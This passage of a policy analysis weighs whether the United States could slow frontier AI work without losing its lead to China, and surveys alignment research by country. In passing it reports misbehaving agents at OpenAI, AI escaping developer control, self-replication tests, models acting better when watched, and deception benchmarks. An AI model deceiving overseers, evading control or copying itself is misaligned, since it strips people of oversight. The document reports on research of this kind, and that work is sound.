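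| May 2021 | 71 | 90 |
| August 2021 | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 30 | 106 |
| January 2022 | 40 | 148 |

Between May and September, China lost about 40 exahashes and the rest of the world gained about 16, so leakage was around 40%. The August figures give nearly the same result. By January the foreign gain was almost twice the Chinese loss, but some of that growth would have happened without a ban. Rauchs (2021) also pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share had been falling sharply before the crackdown. The eventual leakage rate was probably well above 40%, but these figures can't show how far above.

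The machines were unusually easy to move. Miners packed them into shipping containers and needed only cheap electricity and an internet connection at the destination. Each machine works independently, so an operator could move a few at a time and start earning as soon as they were plugged in.

The August figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Nobody could have rebuilt 30 exahashes of mining in a month, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks that many miners had kept going in secret, using foreign internet connections to disguise their location until they felt safer. They relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

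Secret Bitcoin mining has continued in China. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) estimated China's share of world capacity at 15–20%, while Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put it at 14.1%. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, put it lower, at 12.2%, or about 115 exahashes. China's share is much smaller than before the ban, but its computing power is greater because the whole network has grown so much.

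The Cambridge centre cites research suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse, even though reducing that footprint was one of the ban's aims. If so, mining is an example of the danger that opponents of an AI slowdown describe, in which work moves to places where each unit of it does more harm.

Miners who moved quickly to Kazakhstan also ran into problems. The country had power shortages within months, then raised taxes on mining and cracked down on unregistered operators. By mid-2026 it had dropped out of the world's top ten mining countries.

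### Carbon pricing: models predicted more leakage than economists found

Since 2005, the EU has required power stations and heavy industry to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Economists worried about two kinds of leakage, in which cutting emissions in Europe raises them elsewhere. European steelmakers might lose business to foreign ones that paid nothing for their emissions. And if Europe burned less coal and oil, world fuel prices would fall and other countries would burn more.

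In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies that modelled climate policies of this kind. Most estimates of leakage were between 5% and 25%, and the average was 14%.

Studies of the EU scheme's actual effects have mostly found no leakage. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence of it in a 2019 study of trade in manufactured goods. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked at multinational companies, which could shift production to their own factories abroad, and found no sign that they had done so between 2007 and 2014. Neither study tested for leakage through fuel prices.

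This result is only partly reassuring because the rule was mild. Allowances cost less than €10 a tonne for most of 2012 to 2017, and the industries most exposed to foreign competition got many of theirs free. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr did find leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They found that countries with binding targets imported about 8% more carbon in goods from countries without such targets.

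A border adjustment charges importers for the carbon that foreign producers emitted. In the models that Branger and Quirion reviewed, it cut average leakage from 14% to 6%. The EU's version has applied to imports of steel, cement and several other goods since January 2026, too recently for good evidence of its effect on leakage. It has already given trading partners such as Turkey a reason to introduce their own carbon prices, since otherwise the EU collects the money. American testing rules that covered every AI model on sale in the country would work similarly.

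### What carries over to AI

| Case | Mobility of people | Mobility of equipment | Capacity already abroad | Did others copy the rule? | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Most stayed and found other money or foreign co-authors | Cells travel easily, laboratories don't | A few expert groups | Some were stricter, many looser | Unknown; US output recovered by 2007 |
| Recombinant DNA | High for short visits | High for samples, low for secure laboratories | Strong in Britain | Yes, widely | Unknown, probably low |
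| H-1B visas | High, except into the US | Little needed | Companies' own foreign offices | No, Canada stayed open | Roughly 40%, or 90% for the most globalised firms |
| Bitcoin mining | Few people needed | Very high | Cheap power and some existing sites | Not the main destinations | About 40% in three months, then more |
| Carbon pricing | Mattered little | Very low | Large | Slowly | 5–25% in models, none found in the main EU studies |

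Frontier AI, like Bitcoin mining, needs chips and a lot of electricity, but moving it would be much harder. Anyone could ship a mining machine out of China, while exporting advanced AI chips to many countries requires an American licence. A training run also needs many thousands of chips working together, so a lab can't keep it going while moving a few machines at a time. The training sites are large and fixed, like steelworks, although developers can build them faster than steelworks.

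China had to find a huge number of small miners, many of them anonymous, and after five years it still hasn't stopped them. To limit frontier training, the US government would have to watch only a handful of companies with enormous power bills. Secret frontier training in the United States would therefore be difficult, at least while it needs so much compute.

Some of the obstacles are shrinking. Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, because they already have land and power connections. An American lab moving abroad might be able to start sooner at a mining site in the Gulf, Paraguay or Norway than on undeveloped land. But most of these sites would need major changes before a lab could train a frontier model there.

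Research staff are the part of AI development most likely to move in the way Glennon measured. The leading labs already have foreign offices, so in a long slowdown that applied only on American soil, their leakage could approach the 90% she found for the most globalised companies. But the visa limits left those companies free to do the same work in Vancouver, while a limit on a company's training anywhere in the world would not let it move that training abroad.

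The fuel-price problem also applies to chips. If American labs bought fewer of them, Nvidia would have more to sell to everyone else, probably at lower prices. Allied countries would benefit first, and export controls would determine how many of the chips reached China. Without tight controls, a slowdown that reduced American demand for chips could therefore speed up the Chinese developers the US is trying to stay ahead of.

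These cases are much better evidence about whether research moves abroad than about whether a rival country takes the lead. None of them involved a rival that was only a few months behind and could take the lead just by continuing at its usual speed. China's AI labs could overtake American ones even if the leakage rate were zero, because leakage counts only the extra work that a slowdown causes abroad.

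The Bitcoin figure is a reasonable upper limit on relocation in the first few months, because AI equipment is much harder to move than mining equipment. At 40% leakage, work abroad would have to be more than 2.5 times as dangerous as work at home to raise the total danger. If the law applied only within the country, leakage could reach 90% over several years, and work abroad would then need to be only about 11% more dangerous.

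## How much could the United States slow down and keep its lead?

A slowdown uses up the American lead, and simple arithmetic shows how fast. Suppose the lead is *L* months and American labs run at a fraction *f* of full speed for *T* months. In each of those months they lose 1 − *f* months of progress, so half speed costs them half a month every month. If Chinese labs continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by the same amount. But Chinese labs depend partly on American progress, so suppose that a share *d* of any American slowing reaches them too. They then lose *d*(1 − *f*) a month themselves, and the gap closes by only (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*) a month. The remaining lead is:

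*L* − *T*(1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)

The table starts from a US lead of seven months, which is Epoch AI's average since 2023 and falls within the current range of four to nine months. A negative number means China is ahead.

| Slowdown by all American labs | Months of lead left if *d* = 0 | Months of lead left if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week halt | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Three-month halt | 4 | 5.5 |
| Half speed for a year | 1 | 4 |
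| One-year halt | −5 | 1 |

A halt of six weeks, the length of Anthropic's training delay, would shorten the US lead by only about six weeks, even if every American lab stopped all frontier work and China didn't slow at all. The outcome of a longer slowdown depends heavily on the starting lead. If China kept its pace (*d* = 0), a year at half speed would cut a nine-month US lead to three months, but would turn a four-month lead into a two-month deficit.

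Nobody knows *d*, but in a halt it would probably start near zero and rise as Chinese labs ran out of American models to copy. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore probably too optimistic for short halts.

The formula also assumes that both countries would progress equally fast at full speed and that neither suddenly accelerates. Much of the disagreement over whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead is about these two assumptions.

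### What ordinary safety rules cost

The safety laws that American states have passed so far cost companies too little to affect the US lead much. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws like California's SB 53, using tests for dangerous abilities as an example. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company to run its own. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, which makes the testing about a thousandth of the training cost.

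People at AI labs told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real cost closer to 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and checks on where chips are, which campaigners were likely to ask for next. With a 2% higher cost, if the United States could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best, it could instead train one about 9.8 times as big. Even if the higher cost also made the United States 2% slower, it would lose about one week of lead per year by the formula.

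This estimate doesn't apply to a pause, because it covers only the extra cost of training runs that go ahead. A tenfold advantage in chips doesn't help a lab that isn't allowed to train with them. Alexander treats a pause as a separate question and points out that most people who want one also want a treaty that would make China stop. He accepts that the China objection would become relevant if rules ever slowed American AI substantially, especially once China had solved its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s.

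### Nine times the chips

Running frontier research well below full speed would sacrifice far more than 2%. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can absorb that loss as well. Parrack assumes that pacing has safety benefits and examines how it would affect national security. The main claim is that America's real advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, rather than a lead of a few months in research.

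Parrack puts the US compute advantage over China at nine to one. Epoch's figures imply seven to one, the same ratio Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The advantage is smaller for individual labs, as a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once and put more AI researchers to work, but research doesn't speed up in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' models are equally capable. This is close to a square-root rule, under which a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

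Under that rule, an American lab could match its Chinese rival's speed with 29% of its compute. Parrack also considers setting American research compute at twice China's. The American lab would then use 57% of its compute for research and move about 1.4 times as fast as its rival. Its lead would still grow, and the remaining chips would go to safety and security.

If China's full speed is only 53% of America's (1 divided by 1.9), then by the formula, a year of US development at half speed shortens the US lead by about ten days instead of six months.

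But if American labs had been researching almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have grown steadily, and it hasn't. If copying made up the difference, Parrack's estimate would start to apply once Chinese labs caught up. If Chinese labs keep up mainly through their own research, extra compute adds less speed than Parrack thinks, and *d* is low too. Parrack's optimism about speed therefore depends on Chinese labs being followers. The evidence suggests that they are to a moderate degree, so a year at half speed would probably shorten the American lead by more than ten days and less than six months.

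Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall, because accidents already slow labs down. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. That is a good argument for a small slowdown but not for a large one, because OpenAI's 11-day training pause took up only 3% of a year, while working at half speed would lose the equivalent of six months.

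Chips that a lab doesn't use for research can still serve customers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, it would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else (8.5 units against China's 0.5). Parrack imagines these chips running AI workers across the economy and several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports part of this, noting that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more easily than any single training run.

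A country short of chips can still concentrate them on one dangerous model, which limits what the spare US chips can do for safety. Nine times as many defenders would be very useful against a model of similar ability, but might not stop a much more capable one that had escaped its developers' control.

### Pooled chips and exported chips

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. Most of the US advantage in compute per lab would then disappear. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put its entire 10% share into a single project, that project would have at least as much compute as OpenAI.

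CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, as China's most ambitious effort to centralise compute, pooling it across the country much like an electrical grid. But sharing capacity between scattered data centres is much easier than making them work as one training cluster. To build such a cluster, Beijing would probably have to take chips from companies that were using them to serve customers, then move or connect them. That would take months, and American intelligence agencies might well notice in time for American labs to speed up again.

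Failed export controls, another of Parrack's objections, would do more damage. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, of how much compute each country would add during 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to ten times, and allowing Nvidia to sell China its B30A chip would reduce it to about two. That one chip matters so much because, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), it was to have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price, so a buyer could match a B300 for the same money by buying two.

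These ratios describe new chips, so the total stock would shift more slowly. But if the overall American advantage eventually fell from nine to two, and the labs' shares of each country's chips stayed the same, the 3.5-fold advantage per lab would become a slight deficit. A slowdown that seems to preserve the American lead under tight controls could then give China the lead. Tighter controls have the opposite effect, and Anthropic hopes they could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With that lead, the United States could go at half speed for two to four years before China caught up, even with *d* at zero.

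### If AI speeds up its own development

Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally slow down too much and let China pull ahead. It would still have far more chips than China, and on Parrack's figures it could use them to research faster and catch up. Opponents of a slowdown doubt that it could catch up.

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, compares AI with Cold War missiles. During the Cold War, the United States could close a gap in missiles by building more of them. Brose thinks AI is different because better AI helps build the next generation, so whoever is ahead also improves faster. He argues that a country that fell behind might never catch up.

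Recursive self-improvement makes each month of lead more valuable. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in any country whose models pass a certain level, and the United States reaches that level today, seven months ahead of China. By the time China gets there, American labs have made progress that would have taken 14 months at the old speed. The lead is still seven months, but the gap in ability has doubled.

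If American labs stop for three months when they reach that level, China reaches it four months after they restart. The American lead is then eight months of progress at the old pace instead of 14, so each month of the halt shrinks it by two. If the labs stop for ten months, China reaches that level before they restart, and by the time they do, it is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace.

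After a single doubling, the loser could still catch up. A lost lead would be permanent only if research kept accelerating with each generation and the follower could not copy the leader. Lawfare disputes the second condition, arguing that AI knowledge leaks and that competitors rapidly copy and distil it. Such leaks make an American lead hard to keep, but they would also help the United States recover if it fell behind.

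The best evidence on acceleration comes from METR, which had staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks this autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
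- Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

This 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past and is unrelated to Parrack's 1.9, which compares American and Chinese labs. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

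Outsiders can't check the most important evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

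Other evidence was mixed until recently. IFP noted that Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no speed-up as of August. The November record was 14 points above the June one, which looks much more like acceleration, but it depends heavily on one model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's results as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if current trends continue.

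Anthropic's progress so far is far from the runaway process that Brose fears, but it undermines the formula's assumption of steady speeds. This partly helps the case for slowing. If American labs are accelerating because they have better models to do research with, Chinese labs without such models will fall further behind, giving the United States more room to slow down without losing its lead. IFP points out that a "paced" form of automated research could still improve models much faster than labs do today. If full speed rose fourfold, American labs running at half of it would still move twice as fast as they do now. They would lose ground only if Chinese labs had accelerated even more.

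### Slowing research while protecting the lead

Companies can slow research without turning off any chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute a company uses to make its models more capable. In the paper's illustrative example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this and 19% to serve customers. The paper discusses a cap of 15%, with most of the difference going to customers and safety research. By the square-root rule, going from 64% to 15% would slow research to about half speed.

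Larsen and Dean estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. If that means a year of lost progress, a seven-month American lead would survive only if *d* were above about 0.42. They don't think a year is long enough to make advanced AI safe, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy, such as an international agreement.

Leaving deployment alone also limits displacement. Customers don't have to switch to foreign models, and American companies keep earning money and buying chips, so Nvidia has no surplus to sell elsewhere. The main drawback is that Chinese labs can continue to distil American models, since these stay on sale.

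Enforcement would need a good record of what the chips are doing. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, each company logs every job, sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publishes the totals after an independent auditor checks them. Sorting is the difficult part, since plenty of safety research also makes models more useful, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition to sort by.

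*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid that problem by suggesting that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so any capabilities work hidden there would benefit their competitors, including Chinese labs. That makes the rule risky for a country trying to protect its lead.

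Another of their options is to limit the tools rather than the compute. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This would directly slow the use of each model to help build the next, and it would be a much stricter version of Amodei's 60 to 90 days. But nine months is the highest current estimate of China's lag. Chinese researchers might then have tools as good as those American researchers could use, and the United States would be relying on its extra chips to stay ahead.

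All these plans fail if someone steals the best model. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that a start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that a hostile government could do much worse. Harjas concludes that the United States shouldn't let its labs push the frontier until they can keep such attackers out. The argument about timing is sound, even though taking over employee accounts is different from stealing model weights. Labs should secure a model before it becomes good enough to automate research, because a rival who stole it after that would gain both the model and the means to improve it. IFP recommends that the government and its research centres agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility.

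A slowdown also needs rules for when to start and stop. IFP would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks, and shift resources away from that research only when a company crosses a threshold. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the limits on compute as the government measured how quickly models were improving. The government could also set a minimum lead, *R*, and let labs return to full speed when the lead fell to *R*. The slowdown could then last (*L* − *R*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)) months.

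Three months would be a sensible minimum lead, since Epoch thinks a lab may need that long to train a model with a competitor's new method. If the lead is seven months and *d* is zero, American labs could stop for four months or run at half speed for eight before reaching that minimum. If *d* were 0.5, they could do either for twice as long.

It is hard to know when the lead has shrunk to three months. A government that waited for new Chinese models to come out could suddenly discover that its lead was well below the minimum. It would also need to watch Chinese chip supplies and training runs, and IFP wants intelligence agencies to improve their collection on foreign AI development. American companies shouldn't measure the lead themselves, because they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate China's progress to end the slowdown.

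## Where is alignment research done?

Protecting the American lead makes the world safer only if American developers are more careful than those who would otherwise overtake them. The amount of alignment research in a country is one rough sign of how careful its developers can be. The United States publishes the most of this research, but China is second and its output is growing much faster.

### Why the rankings disagree

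A country's rank depends on whether one counts papers, researchers, money or official priorities. China ranks second in papers but has very little independent funding for safety research. Germany publishes slightly more safety papers than the United Kingdom, but the British government has put far more money into testing frontier models.

Translation makes comparisons harder because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains. That report is by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field. ChinAI translates the word as "safety/security" in the title of one think-tank report. A Chinese report on AI *anquan* may be about loss of control, stolen data or banned political content. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that a substantial part of the official tests for Chinese models covers safety as the Communist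 Party defines it. Counting everything labelled *anquan* would therefore exaggerate how much alignment work China does.

English-language counts can also be too broad. The best known come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University data project that trained a model to pick out safety papers from hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* says that its definition is very broad, that the model sometimes picks the wrong papers, and that the results are estimates.

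Company research is the biggest gap in the data. Google, Microsoft and IBM head ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles, and the German engineering company Bosch is eighth. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Both put much of their safety research on their own websites and keep some of it private, so ETO's count is a poor guide to alignment research inside companies.

### Counting papers

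ETO's *AI safety* gives article totals for 2019 to 2024. An article counts towards a country if at least one author works there. The last column covers the most-cited 10% of articles. A dash means the country is outside the top ten.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
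| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | – |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | – |
| Singapore | – | – | 165 |
| South Korea | – | – | 99 |

From 2019 to 2024, American institutions contributed to 21% of the world's safety articles and Chinese ones to 12%, but the gap narrowed quickly. If output in each country grew at a steady rate, the United States went from about 1,500 articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China from about 460 to 2,100. American yearly output would then have fallen from more than three times China's to about 1.2 times.

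Chinese papers don't seem to be much less influential, either. About 14% of each country's safety articles are highly cited. But researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which raises citation counts for any large research community.

ETO's earlier update put the American share at 30% for 2018 to 2023, but the drop to 21% probably isn't real. Thirty per cent of the 45,000 articles in that update is 13,500, which is more than the newer count for a later and busier period. ETO must have changed its data or how it identifies safety papers.

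Safety also makes up a larger share of AI research in the US than in China. The worldwide share is about 2%. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a share of 5% for American papers from 2017 to 2021. China produces nearly a quarter of the world's AI publications by Stanford's count, but only 12% of the safety articles, so safety is roughly 1% of Chinese AI research. These figures are a few years old, and safety's share of Chinese research has probably risen since.

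*How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides more recent data. It used a language model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from papers with no link to a known safety organisation or funder. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with an available full text, only 150 had such a link. The analysis doesn't sort papers by country, but 41% of the NeurIPS authors whom Carnegie traced in 2025 worked in China, so Chinese universities probably account for a good part of the growth.

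### The Chinese community

Concordia counts more narrowly than ETO, so its figures are more useful for judging alignment research. It includes only frontier-model papers with a substantial Chinese contribution, and leaves out security topics such as protecting model weights. In the second half of 2023 and early 2024, the number of such papers rose from about six a month to nearly 15. Concordia's 2026 edition counted 57 in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

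Nobody publishes a comparable count for the United States. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, podcast host Nathan Labenz guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. If the low end were right, China would already produce as many. That is hard to believe because two conferences alone accepted 999 safety papers this year, although those came from all countries and met a looser definition. Labenz's broader conclusion, that English-speaking countries produce several times as many papers as China rather than orders of magnitude more, also fits ETO's figures.

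Most of this research happens at universities. Concordia identified 28 key research groups in its 2026 edition, 20 of them at universities. The 2024 edition listed 11 groups, including some at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. A group qualified for the 2024 list if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three frontier safety papers.

The most productive institution is Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research centre that co-authored about one in ten of the papers. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and that safety isn't its stated focus. But the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, has argued since 2024 that safety should rise in step with capability, an idea he calls the 45-degree line. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he now also chairs the AI safety group of a national standards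 body.

Chinese researchers work on many of the same problems as Western ones, often citing them as inspiration. Their papers since late 2024 include:

- tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help;
- a study of models that behave better when they notice that someone is testing them;
- DeceptionBench, a set of realistic situations for measuring how often models deceive people;
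- SafeSeek, a method for finding the parts of a language model that produce its safe behaviour;
- ways to stop attackers from confusing robots that run on AI models.

SafeSeek is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Interpretability was the weakest area in Concordia's 2024 edition, but Labenz found that more Chinese groups now work on it. He found less research on what kind of character an AI system should have. Chinese researchers mostly want models that follow clear rules reliably. When he asked about basing a model's values on Confucian thought, a professor told him that they were all engineers and none had really studied philosophy.

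Loss of control gets less official attention than the list of papers might suggest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term.

Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. Donors in China gave about 14.6 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but nobody knows how much of that went to AI safety. Foreign charities can't easily fill the gap, because they must either register an office in China or send money through a Chinese partner.

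The source of funding affects which ideas researchers can pursue. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea can work on it for years if they persuade one wealthy donor to fund them. Their Chinese counterparts usually need a university or state laboratory to hire them first. They may have more secure jobs, but fewer of them can spend years on something their institution considers odd.

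Chinese companies seem to have very few alignment researchers. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leads would rather have senior researchers work on capabilities. They run a safety community in China and are seeking funding to help these companies, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But they also teach employees of Chinese labs, and nobody seems to have published a better estimate.

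### China's safety institute

Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which study the risks of advanced AI and in some cases test models. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute* (2025) recounts that the institutes' international network initially left China out. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside an AI summit in Paris.

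CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, with its address and phone number at Tsinghua University. Its members include Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it didn't appear set up to test models itself. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks, but the British and American ones have their own staff and test models directly.

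Some of CnAISDA's members test models, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of those tests sometimes unclear. They think several of the people involved sincerely worry about catastrophe, including Andrew Yao, the only winner of computing's Turing Award in China. They attribute the government's support mainly to a wish to take part in international discussions. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation proposed by China to take over that role. CnAISDA's existence is therefore better evidence of Chinese interest in AI safety than of additional research.

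### The American community

American universities do a lot of safety research. Carnegie Mellon has the most articles in ETO's count, with 646, and MIT, Stanford and Berkeley are all in the top six. Tsinghua is second overall, with 588, and first in highly cited articles.

The United States differs more from other countries in the research done outside its universities. Three companies do a large part of the specialised work. Since 2019, Google DeepMind's staff have contributed to 107 safety papers at the three main conferences, OpenAI's to 74 and Anthropic's to 51. About 600 papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, so these companies contributed to 39% of them, or slightly less if some papers had authors from more than one of the three. Some of this research is done in Britain, by Google DeepMind.

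Nonprofits do much of the rest. MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 of the conference papers, more than any company. The nonprofits depend heavily on one donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next most common charitable funder appears in ten. In early 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a single call for proposals. If the foundation changed its priorities, many American safety groups would be short of money.

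Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference data, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended, with 457. Only nine papers deal with control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. The data undercounts control work by American nonprofits and companies, which often publish in reports and blog posts instead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the company papers it examined covered high-stakes uses and problems such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of academic ones.

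Labenz thinks that much of the reported safety gap between American and Chinese models would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. The American advantage would then be fairly fragile, since it would depend on the choices of two companies. Those companies also employ many of the world's alignment researchers, who could lose their jobs if a halt lasted long enough to ruin the companies' finances.

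### What researchers say they believe

Large international surveys reveal little about whether Chinese AI researchers worry less about extreme risks than American ones. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest in 2023, with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. These results combine all countries, and only about 15% of the people invited took part.

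Grace's 2016 survey compared when researchers from different regions expected powerful AI to arrive. It had 352 respondents, about a fifth of those invited. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 30 years. Those with first degrees from North America put the even chance at 74 years. People who expect powerful AI sooner have more reason to think about its dangers now, but these answers are ten years old and don't directly measure concern.

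A Beijing research group, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, asked 566 people in China about the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. About 27% supported the pause, while about 91% wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models. The respondents weren't a representative sample, and many weren't AI researchers, so the results can't be compared with Grace's.

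Labenz's conversations suggest that Chinese and American researchers talk about risk differently. He asked a Chinese professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues compared estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did. The professor also called *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario in which AI escapes human control, "too political". If many Chinese researchers feel that way, it would be hard to get frank answers from them in a survey on extreme risks, and low stated concern would be hard to interpret.

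### Britain, Canada and other possible hosts

The United Kingdom has the strongest alignment community outside the United States and China. In 2023 its government gave £100 million to a new AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and funds outside research. In 2025 the institute started the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million. A separate British agency, ARIA, has a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. London also has Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and LISA, a shared office for safety groups. When Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers said they hoped to match LISA and Constellation, a similar centre in Berkeley.

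Canada has fewer researchers but some of the best known. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded the Mila institute in Montreal and now runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to design safer kinds of AI. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026), whose advisers include people nominated by China. Mila led 46 of the conference safety papers, although the analysis counted Mila's members more generously than companies' staff. The Canadian government set up a safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

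The European Union's research is spread across many universities. Germany has published more safety articles than any country except the United States and China, and the Technical University of Munich alone has published 340. Unlike most safety institutes, the EU's AI Office has legal powers to evaluate the most capable models. France has its own safety institute, which is a network of existing public bodies.

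Singapore is unusually influential in AI safety for a small country. It ranks seventh for highly cited safety articles, ahead of India and South Korea, and Nanyang Technological University hosts the country's AI safety institute. Singapore also brings together researchers from rival countries. Its second international exchange on AI safety, held in May 2026, produced the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a shared list of research problems.

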